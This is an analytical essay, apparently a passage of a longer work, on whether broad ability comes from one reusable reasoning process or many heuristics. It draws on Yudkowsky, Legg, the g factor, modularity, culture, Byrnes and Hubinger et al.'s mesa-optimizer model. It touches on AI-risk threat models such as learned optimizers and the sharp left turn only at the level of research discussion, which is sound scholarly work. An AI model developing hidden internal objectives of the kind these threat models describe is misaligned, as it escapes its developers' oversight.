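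Whether the router contains a reusable reasoning process depends on how it handles problems that need two specialists. A dispute over a drug patent, for example, involves both chemistry and law. A router that can pick only one specialist would need a new one for each pair of fields, and a thousand specialists make 499,500 pairs. A router that can split the dispute into a chemical question and a legal one, and use the first answer to work out the second, needs no new specialists. But splitting problems and combining answers is a form of reasoning that works much the same way in every domain, so a router that passes the combination test would contain a reusable process.

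The general learner is the hardest to recognize. People who are learning to drive think about every movement, but years later they do most of it by habit. Someone who saw them only on familiar roads might think they had nothing but habits. Soar, a program that Allen Newell developed with John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom in the 1980s, is similar. When none of its rules settles what to do, it searches for a solution and stores the result as a new rule. To tell such a learner from a system that has only a bundle of heuristics, we have to observe it over time in an unfamiliar domain and see whether it forms good new rules there. A single set of test questions could easily fail to show this.

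### What proponents take the process to be

Yudkowsky's candidate for P combines two activities, updating beliefs in the light of evidence and choosing actions by their consequences. He described the choosing to Ngo as a search for inputs to a "result function and then a result-scoring function". In symbols:

$$a^* = \arg\max_a\, S(R(a))$$

R predicts the result of an action a, S scores that result, and the system picks the action with the highest score. For a chess player, a is a move, R(a) is the position it leads to, and S is the chance of winning from there. For a chemist, a is a choice of ingredients and S might be the yield. The search for the highest-scoring action stays the same across domains, while R and S change. Updating beliefs makes R more accurate.

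Yudkowsky argued that because people can get food in two quite different environments, something inside them must be "effectively searching" for movements that end in food. This is suggestive, but a bundle of heuristics with a separate foraging rule for each environment would also get food in both. A better test would be whether people can get food in an environment that no rule covers.

His comparison between a planner and a rulebook is stronger. A rulebook that did as well as a hunter-gatherer would need an unmanageable number of rules of the form "if you observe this, do that", because the world is complicated even when the goal is simple. That seems right, but the planner needs R, which has to contain much of the same complexity, so leaving R out of the comparison overstates the planner's advantage. The advantage comes from using one R for many goals. A map of a hundred towns is enough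 to plan any of the 9,900 journeys from one town to another, while a rulebook would need a separate page of directions for each. The advantage across domains is smaller if chemistry and contract law each need their own map.

Yudkowsky said that humans contain "fragments of consequentialism" whose combined effect roughly approximates a clean search, and that human actions succeed only insofar as it does. He doesn't claim that humans have a clean search module. His view is plausible, but it blurs the distinction between a process and a bundle of heuristics, which premise 3 depends on. A bundle could also approximate the choices a search would make, so one could find no shared parts in a network and still say that it contained the core. The claim that training favours one process over a bundle needs a stricter reading, on which the network physically contains the process and uses it in several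 domains.

Yudkowsky also allowed that a bundle of heuristics might achieve a great deal in a single domain. A "shallow mind" could perhaps prove the ABC conjecture, a famous problem in number theory, by memorizing huge numbers of relatively shallow patterns and searching deeply, without abstracting mathematics as people do. He wasn't sure this would work, but his model of intelligence didn't rule it out.

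Yudkowsky and Ngo disagreed about how separate different abilities are. Yudkowsky thought that people who don't know what theorem-proving shares with making hand axes will imagine the two as more independent than they are. Ngo pointed to the opposite bias, that people will lump human abilities together as long as nobody understands the mechanisms behind them. Yudkowsky agreed, adding that someone who had never heard of the visual and auditory cortex would be more inclined to assume that anything able to see must also hear. Both biases seem real, but that doesn't settle which is larger. The best evidence would be an explicit account of what the abilities have in common. Yudkowsky said he hadn't had much luck explaining that, and that readers might need homework exercises to see it.

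The formula above is part of such an account, but it leaves out how to ignore nearly all of the possible action sequences. With just ten options at each of ten steps, there are ten billion of them.

### The General Problem Solver

Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon ran into this difficulty early. In 1957 they wrote the General Problem Solver, a computer program that kept its method separate from its knowledge of any particular problem. The method, means-ends analysis, has four steps:

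- Compare the present situation with the goal and pick out a difference.
- Look up an action that reduces differences of that kind.
- If the action isn't possible yet, make its preconditions a new goal and start again from there.
- Otherwise carry it out and compare again.

Their example was a parent who wants to take a child to nursery school. The difference between the current situation and the goal is distance. A car reduces distance, but the car won't start. It needs a new battery, and a repair shop has batteries, so the next goal is to contact the shop.

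The program was general in that it handled eleven kinds of task, including symbolic integration and the puzzle of ferrying missionaries and cannibals across a river, as George Ernst and Newell reported in 1969. But these were small problems, and for each one people had to supply the objects, the possible actions, and a table of which actions reduce which differences. The table accounted for much of the success. If it narrows ten options per step to two, a ten-step problem has 1,024 sequences to search instead of ten billion.

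This supports a weak form of premise 2 and counts against a stronger one. One process worked on many kinds of problem, so such a process can exist, but it contributed little wherever it lacked good knowledge. By contrast, DENDRAL, a program that a group at Stanford began developing in 1965, used rules from expert chemists to identify molecules. Its developers came to believe that knowledge mattered more than the general method. Many companies built programs of this kind in the 1980s, but they tended to fail abruptly on cases their rules didn't cover.

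A defender of premise 2 can fairly reply that the General Problem Solver couldn't learn its tables, whereas a neural network might learn both the method and the knowledge. This reply leaves open how much the method adds once a system has enough knowledge.

### Rival accounts of broad ability

The economist Robin Hanson debated the future of AI with Eliezer Yudkowsky in a series of blog posts in late 2008. Hanson argued that a mind's power comes mainly from a large store of facts, skills and methods, built up piece by piece, and much less from its basic architecture. He saw technology the same way. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on a later debate, illustrates his position with mechanical gears, which led to the steam engine and then the railroad, each invention making others possible.

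Yudkowsky replied that people have a visual cortex but no "Car Design Cortex", and can still design cars. In 2021 he told Ngo that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had settled the matter in his favour. Hanson had expected AI to need separate training in many domains, with little generalization between them, but GPT-3 had a simpler architecture and generalized more than even Yudkowsky had predicted.

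This is a good point about how people build AI systems, but a much weaker one about what the systems learn. A simple architecture can learn a million heuristics during training. Yudkowsky described GPT-3 to Ngo as an interaction between "tons and tons of memorized shallow patterns", which is close to a definition of a bundle of heuristics. In a later conversation with Ngo, he accepted these patterns as some evidence for a rival view of AI progress. Hanson's emphasis on content also has support. In the discussion of *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a commenter observed that the machine learning systems closest to being useful relied very heavily on imitating human experts, except for game-playing systems. The commenter also thought it reasonable to postpone judgment on most of the disputed questions.

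In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler turns the bundle into a proposal. He describes a future in which many AI services, such as translation or circuit design, together cover every task that people want done, including the development of new services. The collection is general, but no single agent in it has to be. The proposal shows that broad ability doesn't require one mind, which is important for safety. As with the router, it's less decisive for premise 2, because if the part that develops new services can do so in any domain, it may well contain a reusable process. Drexler would reply that this work also divides into narrower tasks, with people setting the direction.

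The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argues that human thought relies on a bundle of heuristics, an "adaptive toolbox" of simple rules that each suit a certain kind of environment. To judge which of two cities is larger, for example, a person might check clues, such as whether either city is a capital or has a top football team, one at a time, starting with the most reliable. The person stops at the first clue that favours one city and ignores the rest. When information is scarce, such a rule can outperform methods that weigh all the clues, because weights estimated from a small sample would mostly reflect chance. So heuristics needn't be a poor substitute for general reasoning. But something has to select the right tool without being told which one suits a new problem. Gigerenzer's tools also share building blocks, such as rules for when to stop looking, so a toolbox could handle some new combinations.

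Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner set out in 2022, applies a similar idea to motives. When an action leads to reward, reinforcement makes the computations that produced it stronger in similar situations. Over time this builds up many "shards", each of which influences decisions in certain contexts. For example, a child who has enjoyed juice acquires a shard that favours getting juice when it seems available. On this account, there is no single scoring function S behind every choice. Shard theory conflicts mostly with the idea of unified goals. The shards can still share a model of the world and an ability to plan, so one can accept the theory and still expect general reasoning.

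### How simple the core can be

Legg's *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) proves a mathematical limit on how much a simple process can do, which holds even if all these rival views about minds are wrong. The paper studies predictors, programs that read a sequence of 0s and 1s and guess the next digit. A predictor has learned a sequence if from some point on it never guesses wrong again. It may use unlimited time, memory and data. A predictor's complexity is its Kolmogorov complexity, K(p), the length of the shortest program that does the same job.

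Legg's theorem is that a predictor able to learn every sequence of complexity up to n must itself have a complexity of about n or more:

$$K(p) > n - c$$

The proof constructs a sequence that defeats any given predictor. It runs the predictor to get a guess for the first digit and writes the opposite. It then gives the predictor that digit, gets a guess for the second, writes the opposite, and so on forever, so the predictor is wrong every time. The program that generates the sequence is a copy of the predictor with a few added instructions, whose length c doesn't depend on the predictor, so the sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor. If the instructions take 50 bits, a predictor of 1,000 bits fails on some sequence with a complexity of at most 1,050. A predictor that can learn every sequence with a complexity of up to a million bits therefore needs roughly a million bits itself.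 Random guessing doesn't get around this, because the sequence can always continue with the digit to which the predictor assigns the lower probability.

This theorem seems to count against the "relatively simple core structure" in Yudkowsky's list for MIRI, and it does rule out a simple program that can learn everything. Solomonoff induction has a short definition and learns every computable sequence, but it falls outside the theorem only because no computer can run it.

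The same paper does contain an example of a simple core that relies on a lot of content. To show that a complexity of slightly more than n is enough, Legg describes a predictor that runs all programs of up to n bits side by side and follows one whose output matches the sequence so far. Some of those programs get stuck and never produce more output, so the predictor must be given the number that don't, which takes about n bits. The procedure takes a small, fixed amount of space however large n is, so nearly all the complexity is in that number. The predictor is far too slow to be practical, but it's a clear case of a short P with a very large k.

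A simple core can also learn complicated content from experience. For example, a sequence that repeats the same million random bits forever has a complexity of about a million bits, but a short program that looks for repetition will learn it after seeing enough of it. Legg's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it concerns predictors that can learn *every* sequence up to some complexity, including those designed to defeat them. The limit could matter more in poker or war than in chemistry, because a human opponent with a copy of the AI system might choose moves designed to defeat it.

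The defensible version of Premise 2 describes a fairly simple process with a great deal of content, much of which it learns. This is quite close to Hanson's view. The remaining disagreement is about how much a better process would improve a system that already has the content.

### LeCun and Hassabis on general intelligence

A public argument in December 2025 seemed to be about whether general intelligence exists. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". He argued that humans are highly specialized and that their generality is an illusion. He said, for example, that people are bad at chess because they don't have enough memory to explore the tree of possible moves.

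Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialize somewhat. He used "generality" to mean that, given enough time, memory and data, the architecture could in theory learn anything computable, like a Turing machine (a mathematical model of a computer with unlimited memory). He also found it amazing that brains which evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess.

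LeCun and three co-authors answered in February 2026 with *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They argue that even if brains are approximately Turing machines, limits on memory, time and attention let them handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems, and that people feel their intelligence is general because they can't perceive their blind spots.

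Hassabis and LeCun both have a point, but neither point bears much on premise 2. Hassabis's standard is too easy to meet, since an ordinary computer can in theory compute anything computable, and it might be doing so with a lookup table. Because most possible problems are random noise of the kind the no-free-lunch theorems include, LeCun's standard is too hard.

Goldfeder and colleagues' argument for specialization is more relevant. They argue that, with finite energy, a system that concentrates on a few tasks can reasonably be expected to outperform one that spreads itself over infinitely many, because the energy available for each task shrinks towards zero. This holds if work on one task doesn't help with the others, an assumption they state when they compare a narrow system with one that must cover "additional unrelated tasks". If tasks share structure, the general system doesn't have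 to divide its effort in this way. Premise 1 concerns whether tasks do share structure. Goldfeder and colleagues seem to accept that some do, since they recommend that AI acquire generic knowledge and use world models to transfer to new tasks without practice.

On the podcast, LeCun described intelligence as predicting the consequences of actions and using the predictions to plan. Yudkowsky described nearly the same process to Ngo. LeCun denies that this process would make a system general, and he doesn't think current language models have it. According to Fortune (2026), Hassabis also said at Davos in January that today's systems were "nowhere near" human-level AI. Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads DeepMind's Gemini models, was more positive later that year in The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity*. He said the models' reasoning keeps getting more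 general, but they still can't learn from experience.

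## Human intelligence as the leading example

Hassabis's remark about chess resembles the main evidence that Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger give for a general process, which is that people do many things their brains didn't evolve to do. Soares points out that humans landed on the Moon without first going through many generations of natural selection for rocket engineering. In *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, Bensinger gives the examples of astrophysics and category theory, a very abstract branch of mathematics. All three infer that selection for other abilities produced a general process.

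Much of this inference is safe. Natural selection can't have shaped brains for rocketry, which is far too recent and has hardly affected who has children, so the ability must be a by-product of selection for something else. But that by-product could be a lucky combination of older parts instead of a single general process. And even if natural selection did produce a single general process, gradient descent might not.

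Humans weren't selected for doing astrophysics, but they may have been selected for some of the skills it uses. Inferring an unseen planet from the wobble of a star is something like inferring an animal from its footprint, as a hunter does. Bensinger himself makes a small exception of this kind for the ability to tell four objects from five. He uses "general intelligence" to mean "whatever it is that lets human brains do astrophysics, category theory, etc.," which could be a single process or many evolved skills combined with recorded knowledge.

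### The general factor

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that people who do well on one mental test usually do well on others. He attributed this to a general factor, g, that contributes to performance on all of them.

To extract a general factor, a psychologist gives many people the same set of tests and calculates the correlation between each pair of tests. A correlation of 0 means that the scores are unrelated, and 1 means that they rise and fall together exactly. The simplest method then finds the weighted sum of the scores that captures as much as possible of the variation between people. If there are k tests and every pair has the same correlation r, this sum captures the following share of the total variance:

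$$\frac{1+(k-1)r}{k}$$

If ten tests are unrelated, a single factor explains 10% of the variance in scores, no more than any one test would. That share rises to 40% if every pair of tests has a correlation of one third. Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017) report in *The evolution of general intelligence* that g typically explains around 40% of the variance in human test performance. Narrower abilities and the peculiarities of each test account for the rest.

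The factor is one of the most reliable findings in psychology. John Carroll's 1993 analysis of more than 460 data sets persuaded most researchers that it exists, and it predicts success at school and work better than narrower abilities do. Many psychologists also distinguish fluid intelligence, the ability to solve new problems without relying on earlier knowledge, from crystallized intelligence, which draws on knowledge and practised skills. Fluid intelligence resembles the procedure P, and crystallized intelligence the domain knowledge k_d, in the distinction between a reusable process and a bundle of heuristics. According to investment theory, which Burkart and colleagues say has considerable support, people use their fluid intelligence to build up the crystallized kind, a pattern that a single process would produce if it learned most of its content.

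Other mechanisms would produce it too. If all the correlations are positive, it follows mathematically that every test contributes positively to the first factor. Arden and Zietsch (2017) make this objection in the title of their paper, *An all-positive correlation matrix is not evidence of domain-general intelligence*.

The psychologist Godfrey Thomson proposed one such mechanism, the sampling model, in 1916. Suppose a mind has 3,000 small, independent components, and each test draws on a random 1,000 of them. Any two tests then share about 333 components, so their scores correlate at about one third. Across ten such tests, a general factor accounts for 40% of the variance, much as in real data, even though there is probably no component that all ten share.

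In the mutualism model, which Han van der Maas and colleagues published in 2006, mental abilities start out independent in childhood and help each other to grow. A good memory makes it easier to learn words, for example, and knowing more words makes it easier to remember what people say. Here is a simplified version with two abilities, each of which ends up at its own natural level K plus a fifth of the level of the other:

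$$x_1=K_1+0.2\,x_2,\qquad x_2=K_2+0.2\,x_1$$

If the natural levels are unrelated and vary equally from person to person, the final abilities still have a correlation of 0.38.

A general factor could also come from a shared resource. Working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it, has an average correlation of 0.72 with g. Adding memory to a computer can speed up all its programs, even if they share no code.

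The sampling and mutualism models are both compatible with premise 1, because in both, learning one task can help with others. But they conflict with the idea that one process is responsible. The sampling model is an intermediate case, in which many tasks reuse the same parts but no single procedure is used in all of them.

A more basic problem is that g describes differences between people. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* explains that g is a feature of the sample of people tested and doesn't measure how general any one of them is. A reasoning process that was the same in everyone would add nothing to the correlations between test scores, because it wouldn't vary. And a childhood illness that damaged a hundred separate mechanisms at once in some people would create correlations between those mechanisms. The same caution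 applies to AI models, whose benchmark scores also correlate.

### The general factor in other animals

According to Burkart and colleagues, g explains 30–40% of the variance in rodents' performance, nearly as much as in humans, which suggests that g doesn't measure whatever got humans to the Moon. In mice it also predicts some simple reasoning, such as working out by exclusion what an unfamiliar item means. In one study of 30 rhesus macaques the share was 48%, and in another of 68 border collies it was 17%. Most bird species tested so far give results like those for mice and humans, according to *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons* (2024), though song sparrows don't.

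The evidence from great apes is mixed. Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave physical and social tasks to 106 chimpanzees and 105 two-year-old children, and didn't find a general factor in either group. A later study of 99 chimpanzees used slightly different tasks and did find one. The result evidently depends a good deal on the choice of tasks, and tests for humans usually leave out the social ones.

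Burkart and colleagues conclude that general intelligence may be widespread among mammals, though they want further tests, especially in primates, of whether g measures it. Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution*, object that g is a statistical abstraction and that nobody can infer from it how a mind works or evolved. It's also unclear whether the same mechanisms produce g in different species. *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks* mentions the suggestion that animals may depend more on learned associations and humans more on rules.

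The comparison weakens g as evidence for the argument, whichever explanation of the mechanism is right. Mice can have a general factor about as large as people's and still be unable to learn astrophysics. The size of the factor reflects how strongly different abilities correlate across individuals, not how many kinds of problem an individual can solve.

### The case for specialized modules

Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, two founders of evolutionary psychology, argue that the mind contains many specialized mechanisms. When a problem affects survival and recurs predictably over many generations, natural selection favours a fast, built-in solution that needs little learning. Birds that store food, for example, can remember places very well without being clever in other ways. A general-purpose mind would have to work out which things around it matter and choose among an enormous number of possible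 actions, often quickly. It would also have to learn about rare dangers from very few examples.

Cosmides and Tooby's best-known evidence comes from a puzzle that Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. Four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and people must choose which to turn over to check the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is E and 7, and usually fewer than a quarter of people get it. But when the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over 18, and the cards stand for a beer drinker, a cola drinker, a 25-year-old and a 16-year-old, most people correctly check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old, even though the logic is the same. Cosmides and Tooby infer that humans have a specialized mechanism for detecting cheats.

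This is a fairly direct test of premise 2, and the result counts somewhat against it, because a single reasoning process should do about equally well on both versions. One possible reply is that people know much more about underage drinking than about vowels on cards, so the process has more knowledge to use. People can also learn the logic and then solve both versions, which a mechanism that only detects cheats wouldn't explain.

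Brain biology poses a further difficulty for the argument from shared structure, which assumes that one general process needs fewer resources than many special ones. Burkart and colleagues point out that general processes may need a disproportionate amount of brain tissue, which uses a lot of energy, and that they are less reliable at producing behaviour that helps an animal survive. Special solutions could well need fewer resources for an animal that faces the same few problems all its life.

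Strictly specialized modules can't explain rocketry, however, because by definition they work only on the problems they evolved for. Defenders of a fully modular mind often use a looser definition that allows central control and modules that learn. Burkart and colleagues observe that this looser definition is compatible with general intelligence. They add that there is little direct evidence, even in invertebrates, that separate adaptive functions have separate neural units, and that new functions seem mostly to reuse existing tissue. Fast, automatic behaviour doesn't show that a module evolved either, since people who solve algebraic equations without effort once had to learn how. Burkart and colleagues think that both human and animal minds combine evolved modules with skills that general learning has made automatic.

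### Training one ability and testing another

If people use a single process for all kinds of reasoning, exercising it on one task might improve performance on others. Programs that train working memory rely on roughly this idea, as do some claims about the benefits of chess and music lessons.

Sala, Aksayli and colleagues (2019), in *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training*, combined existing meta-analyses covering 21,968 participants. Working-memory training improved performance on other memory tasks (near transfer) by 0.30 standard deviations. Some of that was probably a placebo effect, and some arose because studies with disappointing results are less likely to be published. The improvement fell to 0.19 when they compared trainees only with people who did another demanding activity and corrected for the missing studies. That would put the average trainee ahead of about 58% of the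 comparison group. After the same corrections, the effect on more distant abilities, such as reasoning and language, was zero, and it remained zero when they added studies of video games, music and chess.

Studies of particular programs and groups reach similar conclusions. Aksayli, Sala and Gobet (2019), in *The cognitive and academic benefits of Cogmed*, pooled 50 studies of a commercial memory program and found almost no effect on distant abilities. Sala and Gobet, in *Working memory training in typically developing children*, found that training improved other memory tasks in proportion to their similarity to the training. However, *Near and far transfer*, a reanalysis of Sala and Gobet's data on music lessons, found a significant effect and attributed their null result partly to not separating near transfer from far.

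These results count against the idea that practice on one task strengthens a shared process, but they are weaker evidence against the process itself. A calculator doesn't get better at subtraction by doing lots of addition, even if the same circuits handle both. Sala and colleagues say that people who excel in several fields do so because of a general ability to learn, rather than because of transfer from one field to another.

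Premise 3, though, is that *varied* training produces the process, and a few weeks of memory exercises aren't varied. School is a closer comparison, because it lasts for years and covers many subjects. Education seems to raise IQ scores, but researchers disagree about whether it improves general ability or only the particular skills the tests require.

### Culture

In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that people give individual intelligence too much credit, and that humans do so well mainly because they learn from each other and accumulate what they learn. One of his examples is the expedition of Burke and Wills, who ran short of food in the Australian interior in 1861. They ate nardoo, a fern that local people also ate, but didn't use the local preparation that made it much less toxic. Both men died. They presumably had as much general intelligence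 as anyone else, but it wasn't enough to replace a method that others had developed over generations.

Herrmann's experiments fit this account. The two-year-olds did no better than chimpanzees on tasks about space, quantities and causes, but clearly outperformed them on social tasks, which included learning from others. The children were very young, and a gap in physical reasoning may appear later.

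In Henrich's view, the Moon landing is poor evidence of what a brain can do by itself. Roughly 400,000 people worked on the Apollo programme, and they built on centuries of mathematics and chemistry. They also got some of their methods of reasoning from their culture, such as algebra and the controlled experiment. So part of general problem-solving may be learned from books rather than evolved.

Soares mentions the objection that culture gave humans their power over other animals, but chooses not to argue the point. One good reply is that nobody has managed to teach calculus to a chimpanzee, so human brains must contribute something, and a brain that learns calculus can also learn contract law. Burkart and colleagues also suggest that culture and general ability evolved together. An animal that watches others still has to practise alone, so selection for learning from others also favours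 general learning ability. Culture may therefore help explain how a general process evolved. But it also greatly reduces what that process has to achieve in any one person, who only has to absorb what others know and add a little to it.

### From natural selection to gradient descent

Quintin Pope, one of the originators of shard theory, uses culture to argue that the human example is not evidence for a sudden jump in AI abilities. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) compares how fast genes and brains change. A brain that makes two small updates per second makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while the genes of the species change only slightly. In most species nearly all that learning disappears when the animal dies, but human culture preserves some of it. Pope estimates that even if only a ten-thousandth survives, culture advances about 100,000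 times faster than biological evolution.

On this account, humans took off because they got around a severe bottleneck. AI developers don't have that bottleneck, because they put most of their computing power into training one large model and keep the result, rather than training billions of short-lived learners and throwing away what each one has learned. Pope accepts that AI might still advance very fast, for example if AI systems speed up AI research, but he thinks the reasons would be different.

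His argument about breadth matters more here. Pope attributes the range of human abilities to the wider training data that people accumulated through science, not to a small change in the brain. On this view, ancient and modern humans are like two training runs of the same system on different data. An astrophysicist, for example, has spent years studying astrophysics. If that comparison is right, most human expertise is an example of a learning method that can be useful in many domains, as gradient descent already is, rather than an example of premise 4, which says that the process works in domains it was not trained on.

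Pope's title goes too far. If humans had needed a million years of separate evolution for each new science, that would have been a reason to doubt that AI systems will become general, so the fact that humans didn't need this must count at least slightly in the other direction. His history is also uncertain. Many animals pass on some learned behaviour, and young chimpanzees learn to use tools from their elders, so it isn't obvious why only humans escaped the bottleneck so dramatically. Nor does passing on knowledge explain how the first people to do astrophysics worked it out without a textbook.

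Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, builds a new version of the argument around that last kind of achievement. He agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of AI training. He prefers an analogy in which the genome corresponds to the code programmers write, and learning within a lifetime corresponds to training. He imagines a demigod called Ev who designs humans 100,000 years ago, gives them a learning algorithm and some innate drives, and leaves. When Ev comes back, people with the same design have invented biology, nuclear weapons and video games.

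Byrnes says this takes three ingredients: generating ideas, selecting the good ones, and building on them without limit. He thinks Pope's account covers only the first, which includes passing ideas on. If you lock a group of mathematicians in a building for a month with pens and paper, they will come out knowing more mathematics, despite having no new data. They can do this because they have some sense of whether an idea is plausible and fits with what they already know. Byrnes argues that the combination works in any orderly universe, since the scientific method that worked for 17th-century physics also works for modern biotechnology. This argument is close to premises 1 and 2 and supports them better than the Moon landing alone does.

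It works less well in some domains than in others. Byrnes discusses the objection that people have made little progress in fields such as moral philosophy and economics, where they seldom get clear evidence that they are wrong. He sees some truth in this but considers it much too strong. He also judged that the AI models available to the public when he wrote did not have all three ingredients to any significant degree, mainly because the things they worked out while running didn't permanently change their knowledge. He expected later systems to acquire all three, probably over more than one training run.

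The new analogy supports premise 3 less well than the older one did. Ev writes the general learning algorithm herself, as a programmer would. If AI gets one that way, then training on many tasks didn't produce it. In the older analogy, natural selection started with specific problems and produced a general learner that no one designed. Soares relies on this when he says that selection "managed to stumble into general intelligence" with no understanding or foresight.

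Human intelligence shows that general problem-solving can emerge from facing varied problems, but a single success is weak evidence about how often it does. Many animal lineages have faced such problems for hundreds of millions of years, and only one has developed astrophysics. Even that case is hard to interpret, because people could only ask the question on a planet where general problem-solving had emerged.

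Natural selection was also limited by the size of the genome, a constraint that gradient descent doesn't share. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, or 750 megabytes, while the brain has roughly 100 trillion connections. Genes can't specify each connection, let alone a separate rule for every situation a person might meet, so the brain has to learn. Gradient descent adjusts every weight of a network directly, and a network with billions of weights can store a great many separate rules.

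## Why training might produce search instead of many tuned rules

Limited training might force a network to develop a general procedure, even though limited storage space doesn't, because gradient descent has only so many steps to find good values for all the separate rules. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) presents a small mathematical model of this idea, which is probably the most explicit argument for premise 3.

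A mesa-optimizer is a trained model that itself searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective it represents internally. The definition depends on how the model works, not on what it achieves. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very well, but it doesn't search for ways to do so; its designer did that. A network of tuned rules can likewise perform well without searching, because training did all the searching in advance.

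### The optimization-power model

Optimization power measures how far a process narrows down a set of possibilities, with one bit for each halving. Picking one route out of 1,024 takes ten halvings, or 10 bits. Hubinger and colleagues suppose that a given level of performance requires some minimum number of bits. Training can supply those bits by tuning a rule for each situation, or it can build a search that supplies them when the model runs.

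The model has four quantities:

- N is the number of instances, or separate situations, in the environment. Each one needs a completely different policy.
- P is the number of bits that training can supply, which is roughly proportional to the number of training steps.
- x is the number of bits that the trained model's own search supplies in each instance.
- f(x) is the number of bits of training needed to build a search that powerful.

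The P − f(x) bits that remain go into tuning rules, and the N instances have to share them. They don't have to share the search, which runs afresh on whichever instance comes up. Each instance therefore gets (P − f(x))/N bits from tuning and x bits from search. If training settles on the amount of search that makes this total as large as possible, then

$$x^*=\arg\max_x\ \frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x\qquad\text{subject to } P-f(x)\ge 0$$

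Adding one bit of search takes about f′(x) bits of training. Each of the N instances then gets f′(x)/N fewer bits of tuning and one more bit of search, so adding search is worthwhile until f′(x) reaches N or the training budget runs out.

For example, if P is 10,000 bits and f(x) is 100x², the slope f′(x) is 200x. The best x is therefore N/200, up to a maximum of 10, where search uses the entire budget.

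| Instances (N) | Best x | Training bits spent on search | Total bits per instance | Total without search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 100 | 50.5 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 2,500 | 12.5 | 10 |
| 2,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 10 | 5 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 10 | 1 |

Search hardly matters with 200 instances, but with 2,000 the system relies on it entirely. More variety lowers the performance of any design, but it lowers that of tuned rules much more. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with plants, whose responses have to be simple because evolution's tuning is spread over a huge range of situations, while an animal with a nervous system can adapt to the situation it is in.

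A larger training budget reduces search's share. With 2,000 instances and 100,000 bits, the best x is still 10, but tuning now supplies another 45 bits, so search provides only 18% of the total. Hubinger and colleagues similarly argued that developers at the time spent far more computing power on training many models than on running them, which favoured networks of highly tuned heuristics.

### How much the assumptions matter

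Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with questionable assumptions. The assumption that every instance needs a completely distinct policy fits especially poorly with the argument from shared structure. It implies that the instances share only the method of optimizing, while the argument starts from the claim that they share much more.

Suppose instead that each tuned rule works in ten instances. Two thousand instances then need only 200 sets of rules, and the best amount of search falls from 10 bits to 1, as in the top row of the table. Shared structure makes heuristics more reusable too, so in this model it weakens the case for search unless it also makes search easier to build.

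Training might produce search instead of many tuned rules. A search has to predict the results of possible actions, and in chess the same rules govern every position, so a network has to learn them only once. This fits the model's other important assumption, that f(x) doesn't depend on N. Hubinger and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that optimization looks much the same in any environment, though they accept that f(x) will depend somewhat on the environment.

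The defence works well if the instances are chess positions and much less well if they are domains. A search for the best wording of a contract needs predictions about courts, and knowing how chess pieces move doesn't supply them. Suppose search needs 4 bits of specific knowledge to work on each of 2,000 instances. That takes 8,000 of the 10,000 bits, and a search built with the remaining 2,000 would supply only about 4.5 bits. Tuned rules alone would supply 5, so search is no longer worthwhile.

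Training has to build in less knowledge when the problem supplies it, as when a user provides the contract and the relevant statutes. Hubinger and colleagues also point out that a system needs less built-in information if it can work out the important features of its environment while running. But the model supports premise 3 most clearly within a single domain that has fixed rules and an enormous number of situations. Extending it to one process for chess, chemistry and law requires assuming that building in knowledge of each domain takes much less training than tuning rules for it.

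It also isn't clear what to count as an instance. Chess could be one instance or a vast number of them, and Hubinger and colleagues admit that their definition of N is vague for this reason. The model implies that more variety of a given kind favours search, but it can't be used to predict how much is enough.

### What pushes training towards rules

Search is slow because it has to generate and evaluate each option, while a tuned rule gives its answer almost immediately. If training penalizes running time, Hubinger and colleagues expect it to work out useful heuristics in advance instead of leaving the model to search when it runs. They conjecture that the smallest logic circuit that solves a problem is never a mesa-optimizer, and neither is the one with the fewest steps from input to output. A penalty on the length of the model's description should instead favor search, since a short search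 procedure can replace a long list of answers.

Most networks have a time limit even if nobody penalizes slow computation. A network with 15 layers performs 15 rounds of calculation and then produces its output, so it can't run a search that needs 50 rounds in sequence.

Training also has to be able to reach search through small steps of gradient descent, each of which has to reduce the loss, at least approximately. Part of a search mechanism may not help on its own. For example, a network that can predict the results of its options gains little if it can't compare them. If every path to a working search passes through networks that perform worse than the current one, training may never get there.

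The numerical example shows how serious this could be. Suppose that search takes 4,000 bits before it does anything useful, so that f(x) is 4,000 + 100x². The best amount of search is then zero up to about 1,265 instances, where it jumps to 6.3 bits. This looks like a small version of the sudden change that Soares predicts. But gradient descent makes small changes instead of comparing finished designs, so it would have to add the first 4,000 bits with no improvement along the way. Training might therefore keep producing heuristics long after search had become the better choice.

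This problem is smaller if each part of a search is useful on its own. A chess network that learns where a knight can go will judge the current position better, and it can later reuse what it learned to work out what a knight could do after the next move.

Narrow tasks make search unnecessary. A few simple rules are enough to play noughts and crosses perfectly, so training does not favour anything more elaborate. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that developers could use this by building many restricted services of the kind Drexler describes. Developers can also write the search themselves and let the network supply only the objective, which reduces the benefit of the network learning its own search.

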